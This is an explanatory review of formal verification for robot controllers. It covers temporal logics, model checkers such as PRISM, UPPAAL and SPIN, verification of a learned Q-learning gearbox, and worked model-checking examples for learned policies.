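# Formal verification of reinforcement learning in robotics: the state of the art in 2018

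## What verifying a learned robot policy involves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifting to the actions that earn more. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Both are useful in robotics, where many movements are hard to program by hand and a robot that moves wrongly can hurt people.

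By 2018 few researchers had combined formal verification with reinforcement learning in robotics. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018) surveyed a core set of 63 papers. They called machine learning systems "notoriously difficult to formally verify", though they noted that some work had begun to appear. Part of the difficulty is that training produces a learned controller, as a table or neural network full of numbers, rather than a programmer writing it. Training may also keep changing the controller after the robot is in use.

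### How a robot learns a policy

The usual mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model with states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions do not affect these probabilities. A *policy* is the rule, learned or written by hand, that gives the robot's action in each state. The policy and the robot's physics together form a *closed loop*, in which each step's output feeds into the next step.

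After every step the learner receives a reward $r$. Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement learning for control*, define the value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s_0$ as the expected sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} r_{k+1}\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. The aim is a policy with the highest possible value from every state. Control engineers often state the same problem as minimising costs, which are negative rewards.

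Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, pursues this aim with a table. Each entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives $r$, the algorithm revises one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

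The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the entry is 2, $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, the reward is 1 and the best entry for the next state is 5. The bracket is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the new entry is (1 − 0.1) × 2 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 2.35. In each state, the policy takes the action with the largest entry in the table.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning's value estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The estimates must be stored in a look-up table, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. Rewards must be bounded, and the mean reward must depend only on the current state and action. For each state and action, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as they do when the rate on the $n$th visit is $1/(n+1)$.

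Exploration means trying everything, which sometimes requires taking an action that looks bad. A common scheme, $\varepsilon$-greedy, takes the best known action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. A physical robot actually carries out the random action. Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) point out in a NASA report, *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, that limiting exploration makes the robot more predictable but can severely reduce how well it learns.

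Q-learning is *model-free* because it never needs the transition probabilities. Other methods start with a model, or estimate one from data and plan with it. Buşoniu and colleagues call only the first kind "model-based" and the second "model-learning", but AI researchers tend to call both "model-based". In practice, verification depends on whether a usable model exists at the end of training, and even a model-free learner can estimate one separately while it trains.

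Tables suit small problems. Joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so practitioners usually replace the table with a function approximator, often a deep neural network, and the 1992 theorem no longer applies. In 2018, Buşoniu and colleagues judged that the stability of reinforcement learning was still largely an open question. Network policies have since become far more capable, but *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) still lists poor interpretability, poor generalisation to unfamiliar settings and vulnerability to adversarial inputs among their known weaknesses.

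### Stating the requirement

Verification checks whether a model satisfies a *specification*, a requirement written in a language with exact meaning so that it can be checked mathematically. The model is nearly always an *abstraction*, a simplified version of the real system that makes checking feasible. A proof therefore applies to the robot only to the extent that the model resembles it. Roboticists call the difference between a model or simulation and the physical world the *reality gap*.

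Most robot specifications concern what happens over time, and *temporal logics* are a family of languages for such requirements. In linear temporal logic (LTL), $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must keep returning to two offices $O_1$ and $O_2$, stay out of the conference room $C$ while people are using it, and visit the break room $B$ at least once:

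$$\Box\Diamond O_1 \wedge \Box\Diamond O_2 \wedge \Box(C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C) \wedge \Diamond B$$

An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, and a system satisfies it when every possible run does. That is too strict for a robot whose wheels sometimes slip. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts a probability threshold where ordinary branching-time logic has "on all futures" or "on some future". "Branching-time" means that a formula holds or fails at a state, from which many futures fan out. Hansson and Jonsson (1994), in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*, wanted to express requirements such as a 98% chance of service within two seconds of a request. With one step per second, that becomes

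$$\text{request} \Rightarrow P_{\geq 0.98}\left[\Diamond^{\leq 2}\, \text{served}\right]$$

Signal temporal logic (STL) deals with real-valued quantities in continuous time. In an example by Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, a signal $x$ must stay below 6 in magnitude at all times, and whenever a trigger rises it must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300:

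$$\Box\left(|x|<6 \wedge \left(\uparrow\!\text{trigger} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,600]}\Box_{[0,300]}(|x|<1)\right)\right)$$

Signal temporal logic (STL) was designed with circuits in mind, but a formula that limits a signal $x$ after a trigger becomes a flight requirement if $x$ is a drone's tilt and the trigger is a gust. STL also defines a number, called robustness, that measures by how much a signal meets or misses the specification.

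### Ways of checking it

*Model checking* automatically and exhaustively checks a model against a specification, and yields a proof or a counterexample. For a finite model without probabilities, it searches the graph of states. For a model with probabilities, it calculates how likely the specified behavior is. In a teaching example for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, each attempt to send a message succeeds with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01, and otherwise leads to another attempt. The probability $p$ of success without any failure satisfies $p = 0.98 + 0.01p$, so $p$ is 98/99, or about 0.9899. The model therefore meets a requirement that $p$ be at least 0.98, but not one that it be at least 0.99. An MDP also has open choices, but a fixed policy settles them, leaving a Markov chain that the checker can treat in the same way. Large models are difficult to check because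 every extra variable multiplies the number of states.

*Theorem proving* means deriving a requirement step by step from a description of the system, with software that checks each step. It can cover infinitely many states at once, but it requires human labour. In a later example from reinforcement learning, Zhang (2025) used the Lean 4 prover to produce the first machine-checked proof that Q-learning converges, presented in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*. He started with no knowledge of Lean and took three months of part-time work, with help from language models. He undertook the project because published convergence proofs contain mistakes. For example, an erratum withdrew a major result in a peer-reviewed 2012 paper because it was wrong.

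Reachability analysis computes the *reachable set*, all the states a system can get to from given starting states, and checks whether it includes any forbidden states. For example, a cart that starts between 0 and 1 m along a track and advances 0.4 to 0.5 m each second will be between 1.6 and 3.0 m after four seconds, short of a wall at 3.2 m. After five seconds the range is 2.0 to 3.5 m, so a collision is possible. With realistic dynamics, analysts can seldom compute the exact set, so they compute a larger one that certainly contains it. The cart is safe if this larger set doesn't reach the wall, but if it does, the danger may be real or may only result from the overestimate. Such a method is *sound*, meaning it never declares an unsafe system safe, but not *complete*, because it doesn't always reach an answer. Controller designers also work with the *safe set*, a set of states within which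 some controller can keep the robot forever under any disturbance included in the model.

A *runtime monitor* is a program that observes the robot as it runs and reports violations of a requirement or an assumption. It can treat the controller as a black box and needs no model of the world, which makes it attractive for learned policies. Its results apply only to the run it observes. Maler and Ničković acknowledge that monitoring catches faults but doesn't guarantee correctness.

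### Why a good average or a clean test record is not a proof

Reinforcement learning optimises an expected value, which can favour a policy that occasionally fails badly. Suppose a delivery robot receives a penalty of 1 per minute for a completed trip and 1,000 for a trip that ends in a crash. One policy always takes 12 minutes, for a penalty of 12. Another takes 10 minutes but crashes once in 1,000 trips, so its expected penalty is 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 10.99, and a learner that optimises perfectly will choose it. A larger penalty for crashing can reverse this choice, but the faster policy can win again if its crashes become ten times rarer. A requirement never to crash therefore has to be specified as a condition on all runs or on the probability of a crash.

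Van Wesel and Goodloe quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Testing can still support a statistical bound on failure. If a robot completes $n$ independent test runs without failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about $3/n$. Supporting a bound of $10^{-5}$ per run therefore takes about 300,000 runs without failure, under conditions that match those of deployment. The bound also applies only to the policy that was tested, and further training produces a different policy.

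### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

Van Wesel and Goodloe distinguish offline learners, which train during development, from online learners, which keep learning after deployment. (Buşoniu and colleagues use "offline" differently, to mean learning from a batch of data collected in advance.) A robot may learn both ways, starting with a trained policy and adapting it in use.

Once an offline learner has finished training, engineers can freeze its policy. The policy then gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, and it can be treated as ordinary software. Conventional verification assumes that the software being checked doesn't change. An online learner keeps updating its policy, and each update may invalidate the last proof, so van Wesel and Goodloe conclude that verification has to happen at runtime. To reduce the work, they suggest checking only what each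 update changes, provided the original policy met the specification. How much this helps depends on the requirement, as their example shows.

### A learned gearbox

The example is a toy problem, the software of an automatic gearbox that learns by Q-learning with $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration. Van Wesel and Goodloe offer a plan for checking it rather than finished proofs. A gearbox is a small *hybrid system*, which mixes discrete software decisions with continuous physical motion. The state consists of the vehicle speed rounded down to whole metres per second, the engine speed in bands of 500 revolutions per minute (rpm), and the gear. The actions are to shift up, shift down or stay.

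The controller earns a large reward when the car reaches 30 m/s, divided by the time this took, and small rewards along the way for its current speed. It pays a large penalty if the car has not reached 30 m/s after 40 seconds, and another for an action that would break the gearbox, such as a downshift at high rpm. The safety requirements stand apart from the reward:

| Requirement | What a check needs |
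|---|---|
| R1: no downshift in first gear | the policy alone |
| R2: no upshift in fifth gear | the policy alone |
| R3: the controller never takes the engine above 6,000 rpm | the policy and a model of car and engine |
| R4: it never takes the engine below 1,000 rpm, except in first gear | the policy and a model of car and engine |
| R5: no two shifts in immediate succession | a model, or observation at runtime |
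| R6: at least $\eta$ steps without a shift between any two shifts | a model, or observation at runtime |
| R7: learning converges | a proof about the algorithm |
| R8: the rate of convergence has a bound | a proof about the algorithm |

R1 and R2 have the form "in these states, never take this action". If speed runs from 0 to 30 m/s and the engine from 1,000 to 6,000 rpm, the table has about 1,700 states, 341 of them in first gear. If the policy is frozen, a short program can check the chosen action in all 341. Van Wesel and Goodloe list the two requirements under online verification only because their controller keeps learning. Even then, each update changes one entry, so only one state needs rechecking. But exploration can lead to illegal actions even when the table is correct. If a random action is equally likely to be any of the three, a controller with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 attempts an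 illegal downshift in about one of every 30 steps in first gear. Van Wesel and Goodloe therefore propose that the verifier intercept an illegal action and make the learner pick another. Later work developed this idea under the name of *shields*, components that block or replace unsafe actions.

R3 and R4 concern consequences. If second gear turns the engine 1.5 times as fast as third at the same road speed, a downshift at 4,500 rpm leads to 6,750, and nothing in the table of actions contains that fact. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest learning a model of the car during training and then verifying a probabilistic version of the requirement, with PRISM as a possible tool. In PCTL:

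$$P_{\leq 10^{-5}}\left[\Diamond\,(\text{rpm} > 6000)\right]$$

They warn that this relies heavily on the training environment being representative. The report gives this warning too little weight. In a model built from counts, a transition that never occurred in training has probability zero, so the checker will prove that it cannot happen. Rounding can also make a cautious model reject a safe policy, because the model must treat the whole band from 6,000 to 6,499 rpm as forbidden. The method of checking only the changes does not carry over either, because one altered action can lead the car to states it never reached before.

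R5 and R6 cannot be checked from the table alone, because the state does not record the last shift and whether two shifts will follow each other depends on which state comes next. Without a model, the remaining option is to monitor the stream of actions, with R5 written as the LTL formula $\Box(\text{shift} \Rightarrow \bigcirc \neg\text{shift})$, where $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step". Adding to the state a counter of steps since the last shift, up to $\eta$, would help more. Both requirements would then take the same form as R1, though the table would be $\eta+1$ times as large.

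Some assumptions cannot be checked in advance. The design assumes that slopes are no steeper than 20% and that the car moves forwards, which can only be checked on the road, using an accelerometer and a speed sensor. Van Wesel and Goodloe place such assumptions at the bottom of a hierarchy on which the rest of the analysis depends.

For R7, the gearbox as specified does not meet the conditions of the Q-learning convergence theorem. Its main reward and the 40-second penalty both depend on elapsed time, but the state contains no clock. Van Wesel and Goodloe assume convergence on the basis of the theorem, while conceding that such guarantees may not work out in practice. Zhang's machine-checked version does not cover the gearbox either, since it treats the case where actions come from a fixed policy, whereas an $\varepsilon$-greedy controller changes its behaviour as its table changes. For R8,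 *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) reviews bounds on how many samples Q-learning needs and notes that the classical algorithm scales worse with the planning horizon than model-based planning does. Zhang had not yet formalised convergence rates. Convergence is towards whatever the reward favours, so a converged controller may still break R1 to R6.

### Where a guarantee can attach

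A guarantee can apply to the finished policy. Model checking and reachability analysis are well suited to this case. They give the strongest guarantee about behaviour, which is that a particular policy meets a particular specification in a particular model. The guarantee no longer holds after any update to the policy.

A guarantee can apply to the learning process instead of a particular policy. A proof that learning converges is one example, but it is a weak guarantee of safety. It would be more useful to prove that every policy the learner tries during training stays within safe limits. Proofs about the learning process remain valid when the policy is updated, but they depend on assumptions about the environment and the algorithm that may not hold in practice.

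A monitor or shield between the policy and the motors can also check actions as the robot executes them. This works even if the policy is opaque, half-trained or still changing, but a guard that looks only one step ahead can act too late. Suppose the gearbox has just shifted down, the engine is close to 6,000 rpm and the driver has the throttle open. R6 forbids another shift for $\eta$ steps, and staying in gear breaks R3, so every available action violates a requirement. The guard should have refused the downshift, but it needs a model of the car to predict the problem.

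## How robots without learned policies were verified up to 2018

By 2018 researchers had formally verified many robots, nearly all of which followed decision rules that people had written. Luckcuck and colleagues give the fullest account of that work. On 21 May 2018 they searched Google Scholar for formal modelling, formal specification and formal verification of autonomous robotic systems, and looked through the first five pages of results. They examined 156 papers from 2007 onwards and judged 63 to be in scope. They also followed references to other papers for context, but meant to count only the 63.

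### What the survey counted

Nearly half of the 63 papers used model checking. The count of 32 is slightly too high, because the list behind it names one paper on pilotless aircraft twice and includes at least two papers that are missing from the table of 63. Another 10 papers presented software frameworks or architectures for building verifiable robots, 8 combined several formal methods, 3 used theorem proving, and 3 used runtime monitoring. Some papers count more than once.

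The survey also counts the languages in which researchers described the robot and stated its requirements:

| Type of language | Used to describe the system | Used to state requirements |
|---|---|---|
| State machines and similar | 33 | 0 |
| Logics | 6 | 32 (27 of them temporal) |
| Set-based notations, such as Z | 5 | 0 |
| Ontologies (formal vocabularies) | 4 | 0 |
| Process algebras (interacting processes) | 3 | 1 |
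| Other | 5 | 8 |

A state machine and a temporal logic formula are what most model checkers take as input, so the two largest numbers belong together. The tools follow the same pattern:

| Type of tool | Tools and number of papers |
|---|---|
| Model checkers (25) | SPIN 5, PRISM 4, D-Finder 4, UPPAAL 3, NuSMV 2, Beryl 2, SAL 1, Aldebaran 1, unnamed 3 |
| Program model checkers (7) | AJPF 4, MCMAS 3 |
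| Theorem provers (3) | KeYmaera 2, STeP 1 |
| Others (14) | Community Z Tools 3, LTLMoP 2, Alloy 2, seven tools with 1 each |

*A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) suggests that model checking is popular because engineers can easily explain it to people who don't know formal methods, and that theorem provers are rarer because using them requires expert knowledge.

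The survey hardly mentions learned policies. Its one sentence on verifying machine learning cites two papers from 2017, one on bug-free machine learning software and one on the safety of deep neural networks. Neither verifies a robot's policy. The table of 63 papers lists no learned policies, and the word "learning" appears there only in "outdoor learning robot", for a paper that verifies design templates for self-adaptive software.

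The search may partly explain this. None of the three queries includes a term for learning, and a paper on safe reinforcement learning might not describe its subject as an autonomous robotic system. The survey shows how roboticists were using formal methods, but it can't establish that nobody was verifying learned policies.

### PRISM and robot swarms

A robot swarm is a decentralised group of robots that all behave in the same way. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, Konur, Dixon and Fisher used PRISM in 2010 and 2012 work to verify a swarm that forages for objects. They started from a probabilistic state machine that other researchers had published for this task, and wrote the requirements in PCTL.

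A PRISM model consists of modules, each with its own variables, as *Synthesising Robust Controllers for Robot Collectives with Recurrent Tasks* (2024) explains. Inside a module, each command gives a condition and the probabilities of what happens next. A command for a foraging robot might look like this:

`[] state=searching -> 0.1:(state'=grabbing) + 0.9:(state'=searching);`

In the model, a searching robot has a 10% chance of finding an object in each step. The requirement might be at least a 95% chance that some robot brings an object home within 100 steps. PRISM checks whether the model meets this requirement, or calculates the probability.

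Models of robot swarms are large. If each robot can be in one of 5 states, 10 robots have 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. Konur and colleagues reduced the number with a *counting abstraction*, which records how many robots are in each state but not which ones. This leaves 1,001 combinations in the example. The method works only if all the robots follow the same state machine.

A proof for 10 robots may not hold for 11. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017) developed a method for swarms whose size is unknown at design time, and used it to find the proportion of faulty robots at which a swarm stops meeting its requirements. Winfield and Nembrini had earlier found that the type of fault matters too. In their study, a robot that worked except for its wheels held the whole swarm in place, which was worse than a robot failing completely.

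Hoffmann and colleagues (2016) modelled a foraging pilotless aircraft in PRISM and estimated the model's probabilities by running small simulations. The choice of simulator can change the results considerably. In a fire-exit scenario in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), PRISM found 14 states with a robot in the danger zone (about 7% of all states) when the model used low-fidelity simulation data, and 46 (about 23%) when it used high-fidelity data. These percentages are shares of states, which can differ a lot from the probability that a robot enters the zone.

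### UPPAAL and timing

Some robot failures depend on timing. UPPAAL checks *timed automata*, which are state machines with clocks. A transition can require that a certain time has passed, and a state can limit how long the system stays in it. Requirements are written in a timed version of branching-time logic. UPPAAL reports whether the model meets each requirement and gives a trace of events if it doesn't.

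Halder and colleagues (2017) applied UPPAAL to Kobuki, a mobile robot that runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS). ROS programs are separate nodes that send each other messages, and a message can be lost if the receiver's queue is full. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the model included queue sizes and timeouts, and Halder and colleagues verified that queues of selected sizes would not overflow.

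Suppose one node sends a sensor reading every 20 milliseconds, and another empties its queue every 100 to 130 milliseconds. Up to 7 readings can arrive in 130 milliseconds, so a queue that holds 6 can lose one. A test in which the intervals never exceeded 100 milliseconds would miss the fault, but UPPAAL finds it because it checks every permitted interval.

### GWENDOLEN and AJPF

PRISM and UPPAAL check a hand-written model of the robot's software. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is a *program model checker*, which checks the program itself by exploring its possible executions and comparing each one with the requirement.

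These programs are agents written in languages such as GWENDOLEN. A GWENDOLEN agent stores *beliefs* (facts derived from sensors or messages) and *goals*. It also has a library of plans, each with conditions for its use. When a plan's conditions hold, the agent can adopt the plan as an *intention* and carry it out. Researchers call this a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent.

Webster and colleagues (2011) used this method for a pilotless aircraft. They wrote rules of the air in LTL, extended so that formulas could refer to the agent's beliefs. A simple rule of this form, with $B$ for "the agent believes", would be

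$$\Box\left(B\,\text{collision course} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{evade}\right)$$

AJPF then checked whether the agent followed the rules as a pilot would. The team later connected the verified agent to a flight simulator to visualise the scenarios.

Other researchers used AJPF to verify that whenever an agent chose a plan, the alternatives were ethically worse. The scenarios involved brake failure, an erratic intruder aircraft and low fuel. The result depends on the ethical ranking that the programmers supplied. Luckcuck and colleagues criticise several approaches to ethical robots for ignoring situations in which no ethical choice exists.

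Verifying a vehicle platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control, requires both AJPF and UPPAAL. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) used a GWENDOLEN agent to decide when a car should join or leave. AJPF checked the agent's decisions against requirements, including those for joining, leaving and keeping a safe distance. UPPAAL checked timing, using a simplified automaton of the agent in place of its code.

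The split keeps both problems small, but the proof then depends on the automaton matching the program. Kamali and colleagues recognised this and planned to have AJPF generate the automaton. A follow-up paper, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018), added a logic for reasoning about vehicles' positions on the road.

### LTLMoP and controllers built from a specification

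The user gives LTLMoP (Linear Temporal Logic MissiOn Planning) a specification instead of a controller, and the toolkit tries to build a controller that satisfies it. Luckcuck and colleagues report that users can run the resulting controller in simulation or on real robots.

The specification covers both the robot and its surroundings. In one widely used fragment of LTL, called General Reactivity (1), it has the form

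$$\text{assumptions about the environment} \Rightarrow \text{guarantees by the robot}$$

The synthesis algorithm treats this as a game. The environment can make any move the assumptions allow, and the robot must reply with a move that preserves the guarantees. If the robot always has such a reply, the algorithm outputs the replies as a state machine. Lower-level controllers then turn a step such as "go to the kitchen" into continuous motion.

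Sometimes no controller can satisfy the specification. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2011) extended LTLMoP to analyse such cases, with firefighting as their example. Suppose a robot must eventually visit every room but never enter a burning one. If the assumptions allow a room to burn forever, no controller can meet both requirements. The user has to weaken a requirement or assume that fires eventually go out. The second option makes a controller possible, but that controller guarantees nothing in a building where the fire keeps burning.

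Synthesis is also harder on large maps. Kress-Gazit, Wongpiromsarn and Topcu (2011) reduced this difficulty for a driverless car in a city by repeatedly planning only a short distance ahead.

### The Care-O-bot home assistant

Webster and colleagues (2014) studied Care-O-bot, a domestic robot, in a house set up as a robotics laboratory. A set of rules determined the robot's high-level behaviour. According to *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), the researchers translated these rules first into Brahms, a modelling language, and then into the language of the model checker SPIN. They wrote the requirements in LTL. A requirement for such a robot might be that whenever someone leaves the fridge door open, the robot eventually tells them.

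SPIN represents each process in the system as an automaton and combines the automata into one graph that contains every possible order of their steps (*Reverse Engineering of Middleware for Verification of Robot Control Architectures*, 2014). The fridge requirement could fail, for instance, if a higher-priority rule kept interrupting the warning.

Researchers call the rapid growth of this graph *state explosion*, and it affected the Care-O-bot model even though the model contained no physics or camera images. Luckcuck and colleagues report that checking each safety property took about 10 GB of memory.

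If SPIN used 100 bytes per state, ten gigabytes of memory would hold 100 million states. That is too few for 27 independent yes/no variables, which have 134 million combinations. Real models can have more variables because their rules make many combinations unreachable and because SPIN builds the graph as it searches instead of storing every combination in advance.

Webster and colleagues also simplified the problem by assuming a static house whose layout was known in advance. In a 2016 extension, they based the environment model on data from a person who lived in the house for several days. This is more realistic than an invented routine, though a few days of data from one person can't cover everything that happens in a home.

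Besides counting abstractions, researchers can exploit symmetry by treating states as one when they differ only in the labels on identical robots. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) did this for swarm navigation. Such methods need structure to exploit, and a house with one robot, one person and many different appliances has little symmetry.

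### Why hand-written rules were easier to check

Robot software usually has a bottom layer that controls the hardware, middleware such as ROS that connects the components, and a top layer that makes decisions. Most of the methods above check the top layer, where rules refer to named facts such as "door open" or "intruder ahead". A programmer who writes such rules has already done much of the abstraction, because the rules distinguish only a limited number of situations.

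A learned policy may take a camera image or a list of joint angles as input. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, far more than SPIN could enumerate. The verifier has to find a simpler model after training, and training does not ensure that a good one exists.

Counterexamples are also more useful when a robot follows written rules. For a GWENDOLEN agent, a counterexample is a sequence of beliefs and plans, so an engineer can see which plan was wrong and correct it. A counterexample for a neural network still reveals a real fault, but there may be no single line of code to correct. Retraining can fix that case, but it can also change the robot's behaviour in other cases.

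The proof covers the agent's decisions but not its perception. For example, AJPF can prove that an agent flying an aircraft takes evasive action whenever it believes that another aircraft is on a collision course. If the sensors miss the other aircraft, the agent never forms that belief, so the proven requirement holds even though the agent does not evade. This limitation applies to both hand-written and learned controllers.

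Most methods also don't show that the program matches the verified model. Luckcuck and colleagues call this connection the "last link" and found few papers that generated runnable code from a specification. Even in those, they often couldn't tell how the code related to the original model. Program model checkers avoid much of the problem because they check the program itself. Iftikhar and Weyns (2014) took another approach for a group of TurtleBot robots that transported goods. They used a virtual machine to execute the timed automata directly, so the model was also the program.

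The survey does describe one design that allows for an unverified controller, the Simplex architecture. The unverified, advanced controller runs alongside a simpler, verified one. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the verified controller when the advanced one is about to violate a safety requirement. Luckcuck and colleagues discuss this design for unverified navigation algorithms, but it could also be used with a learned policy, provided that the switch happens early enough.

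### What certification bodies wanted

In aerospace and the nuclear industry, a certification body decides whether a system is safe enough to use. Luckcuck and colleagues say that regulators care more about evidence of safety than about the method that produced it. Developers of autonomous robots often had too little evidence, or had it in the wrong form.

Regulators who certify an ordinary aircraft assume that a qualified crew will fly it. In a pilotless aircraft, the software that replaces the crew needs its own certification, and in 2018 the requirements were still being developed. Webster and colleagues addressed this problem by checking their agent against rules that human pilots must follow. Regulators can easily interpret the result because each formula corresponds to an existing rule. However, the check covers only part of a pilot's competence, since pilots must also handle situations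 that the rules don't describe.

Certification usually uses formal results as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a certain context under certain assumptions. The argument has to cover physical design, software and maintenance, so a model checker can support only some of its claims. Denney and Pai developed a method for generating safety cases automatically and applied it to Swift, a pilotless aircraft.

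Luckcuck and colleagues say that home robots had no strong certification requirements, but that developers still had to show the robots were safe and trustworthy. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) cites ISO 13482, a 2014 standard on the safety of personal care robots, along with standards for industrial and collaborative robots.

Developers also had little help choosing a method, since no standard guidelines matched formal methods to types of robot. Luckcuck and colleagues concluded that current techniques were insufficient for certification and trust. They favoured agents that can give reasons for their choices, because a regulator or the public can inspect those reasons as evidence. A learned policy does not come with such reasons by default, so its developers would have needed other evidence.

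### Robot verification of this kind in 2025 and 2026

This line of work continues with many of the same tools. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) connects formal verification with assurance cases, a category of structured arguments that includes safety cases. It builds on RoboChart, a graphical notation for robot software already in use by 2018. Engineers draw timed state machines in RoboChart, and a tool translates them into a process algebra and generates basic checks, such as whether the software can reach a deadlock.

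*Model Checking and Verification of Synchronisation Properties of Cobot Welding* (2024) applies model checking to robots that must coordinate their movements while welding. *Synthesising Robust Controllers for Robot Collectives with Recurrent Tasks* uses PRISM to produce and check controllers for models in which the robots can't observe the whole state. Engineers still specify the models, and the size of the state space still limits what they can include.

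## Model checking a policy after it has been learned

If a robot's states and actions are finite, engineers can check a learned policy with the same tools that check hand-written rules. They stop training, combine the fixed policy with an MDP of the robot's surroundings, and use a model checker such as PRISM to calculate how likely the robot is to reach a bad state. If the probability is too high, they can change the policy and check it again.

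### From a policy to a Markov chain

Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state has only a list of possible next states and their probabilities. If the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$, and the MDP then moves the robot to $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$, the chain induced by the policy has the probabilities

$$P(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,T(s,a,s')$$

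Gross and Spieker (2024) give an example in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. In state A, the policy chooses the action "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to state B with probability 0.2. The chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

The next step is to find $p_s$, the probability that a robot starting in state $s$ ever reaches a bad state. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues (2015), in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, state the standard equations:

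$$p_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is bad} \\ 0 & \text{if no path leads from } s \text{ to a bad state} \\ \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,p_{s'} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This gives one linear equation per state, and the system has exactly one solution. Without the second line, the solution would not be unique. For example, for a charging dock that the robot never leaves, the third line reduces to $p = p$, which is true of every number.

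### A robot near a staircase

Suppose a robot has to cross a landing. From the start it reaches its goal with probability 0.9 and the edge of the stairs with probability 0.1. From the edge it falls with probability 0.2 and returns to the start with probability 0.8. The equations are

$$p_{\text{start}} = 0.1\,p_{\text{edge}}, \qquad p_{\text{edge}} = 0.2 + 0.8\,p_{\text{start}}$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $p_{\text{start}} = 0.02 + 0.08\,p_{\text{start}}$, so the chance of falling is 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. The policy fails a requirement that this chance be at most 2%. The robot's first approach to the edge contributes exactly 2 percentage points, and the rest comes from trips on which it returns to the start and reaches the edge again.

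Suppose engineers repair the policy by giving the robot a different action at the edge, which they believe cuts the risk there from 0.2 to 0.1. The chance of falling becomes 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%, and the model checker proves that the policy meets the limit. If the new action is no safer on the real stairs, however, the robot still falls on 2.2% of its trips and breaks the limit, even though the proof holds for the model.

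### Where the probabilities come from

Engineers can read the policy's action probabilities from its table or network, but the probabilities of what happens after each action are harder to obtain. Gross and Spieker start from an MDP that someone has already written, which is reasonable for a game with known rules. For a robot, engineers usually have to estimate the probabilities of each action's outcomes from recorded runs.

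Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, model checked the learned policy of an agent that crosses a 6 × 6 grid while an adversary tries to collide with it. After 2,000 training episodes, they built a Markov chain from the agent's Q-values over the next 100 episodes. They then used PRISM to calculate, for example, the probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps.

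The states in their chain include the agent's location but not the adversary's. The same square can be safe or dangerous depending on where the adversary is, and the chain averages over the two cases. Adding the adversary's location would correct this, unlike collecting more data, but could increase the number of states from 36 to 36 × 36 = 1,296.

Even with the right states, the estimates contain errors. In the staircase example, if $e$ is the risk of falling from the edge, the chance of falling on a trip is

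$$p_{\text{start}} = \frac{0.1e}{0.9 + 0.1e} = \frac{e}{9+e}$$

The robot meets the 2% limit as long as $e$ is below about 0.184. Suppose engineers try the new action 20 times with the robot on a tether, and the robot slips twice. Their estimate of $e$ is 0.1, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.32. At the upper end, the chance of falling is 3.4%. If the robot slips 10 times in 100 tries, the estimate is the same, but the interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.18, and the chance of falling at the upper end is 1.9%. Only the larger trial supports the claim that the repaired policy meets the limit.

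The larger trial also takes much longer if the engineers wait for the robot to reach the edge by itself. The robot reaches it on one in ten departures from the start, so 100 visits take about 1,000 departures. With a safer policy, the robot would visit the edge less often and produce even less data about it.

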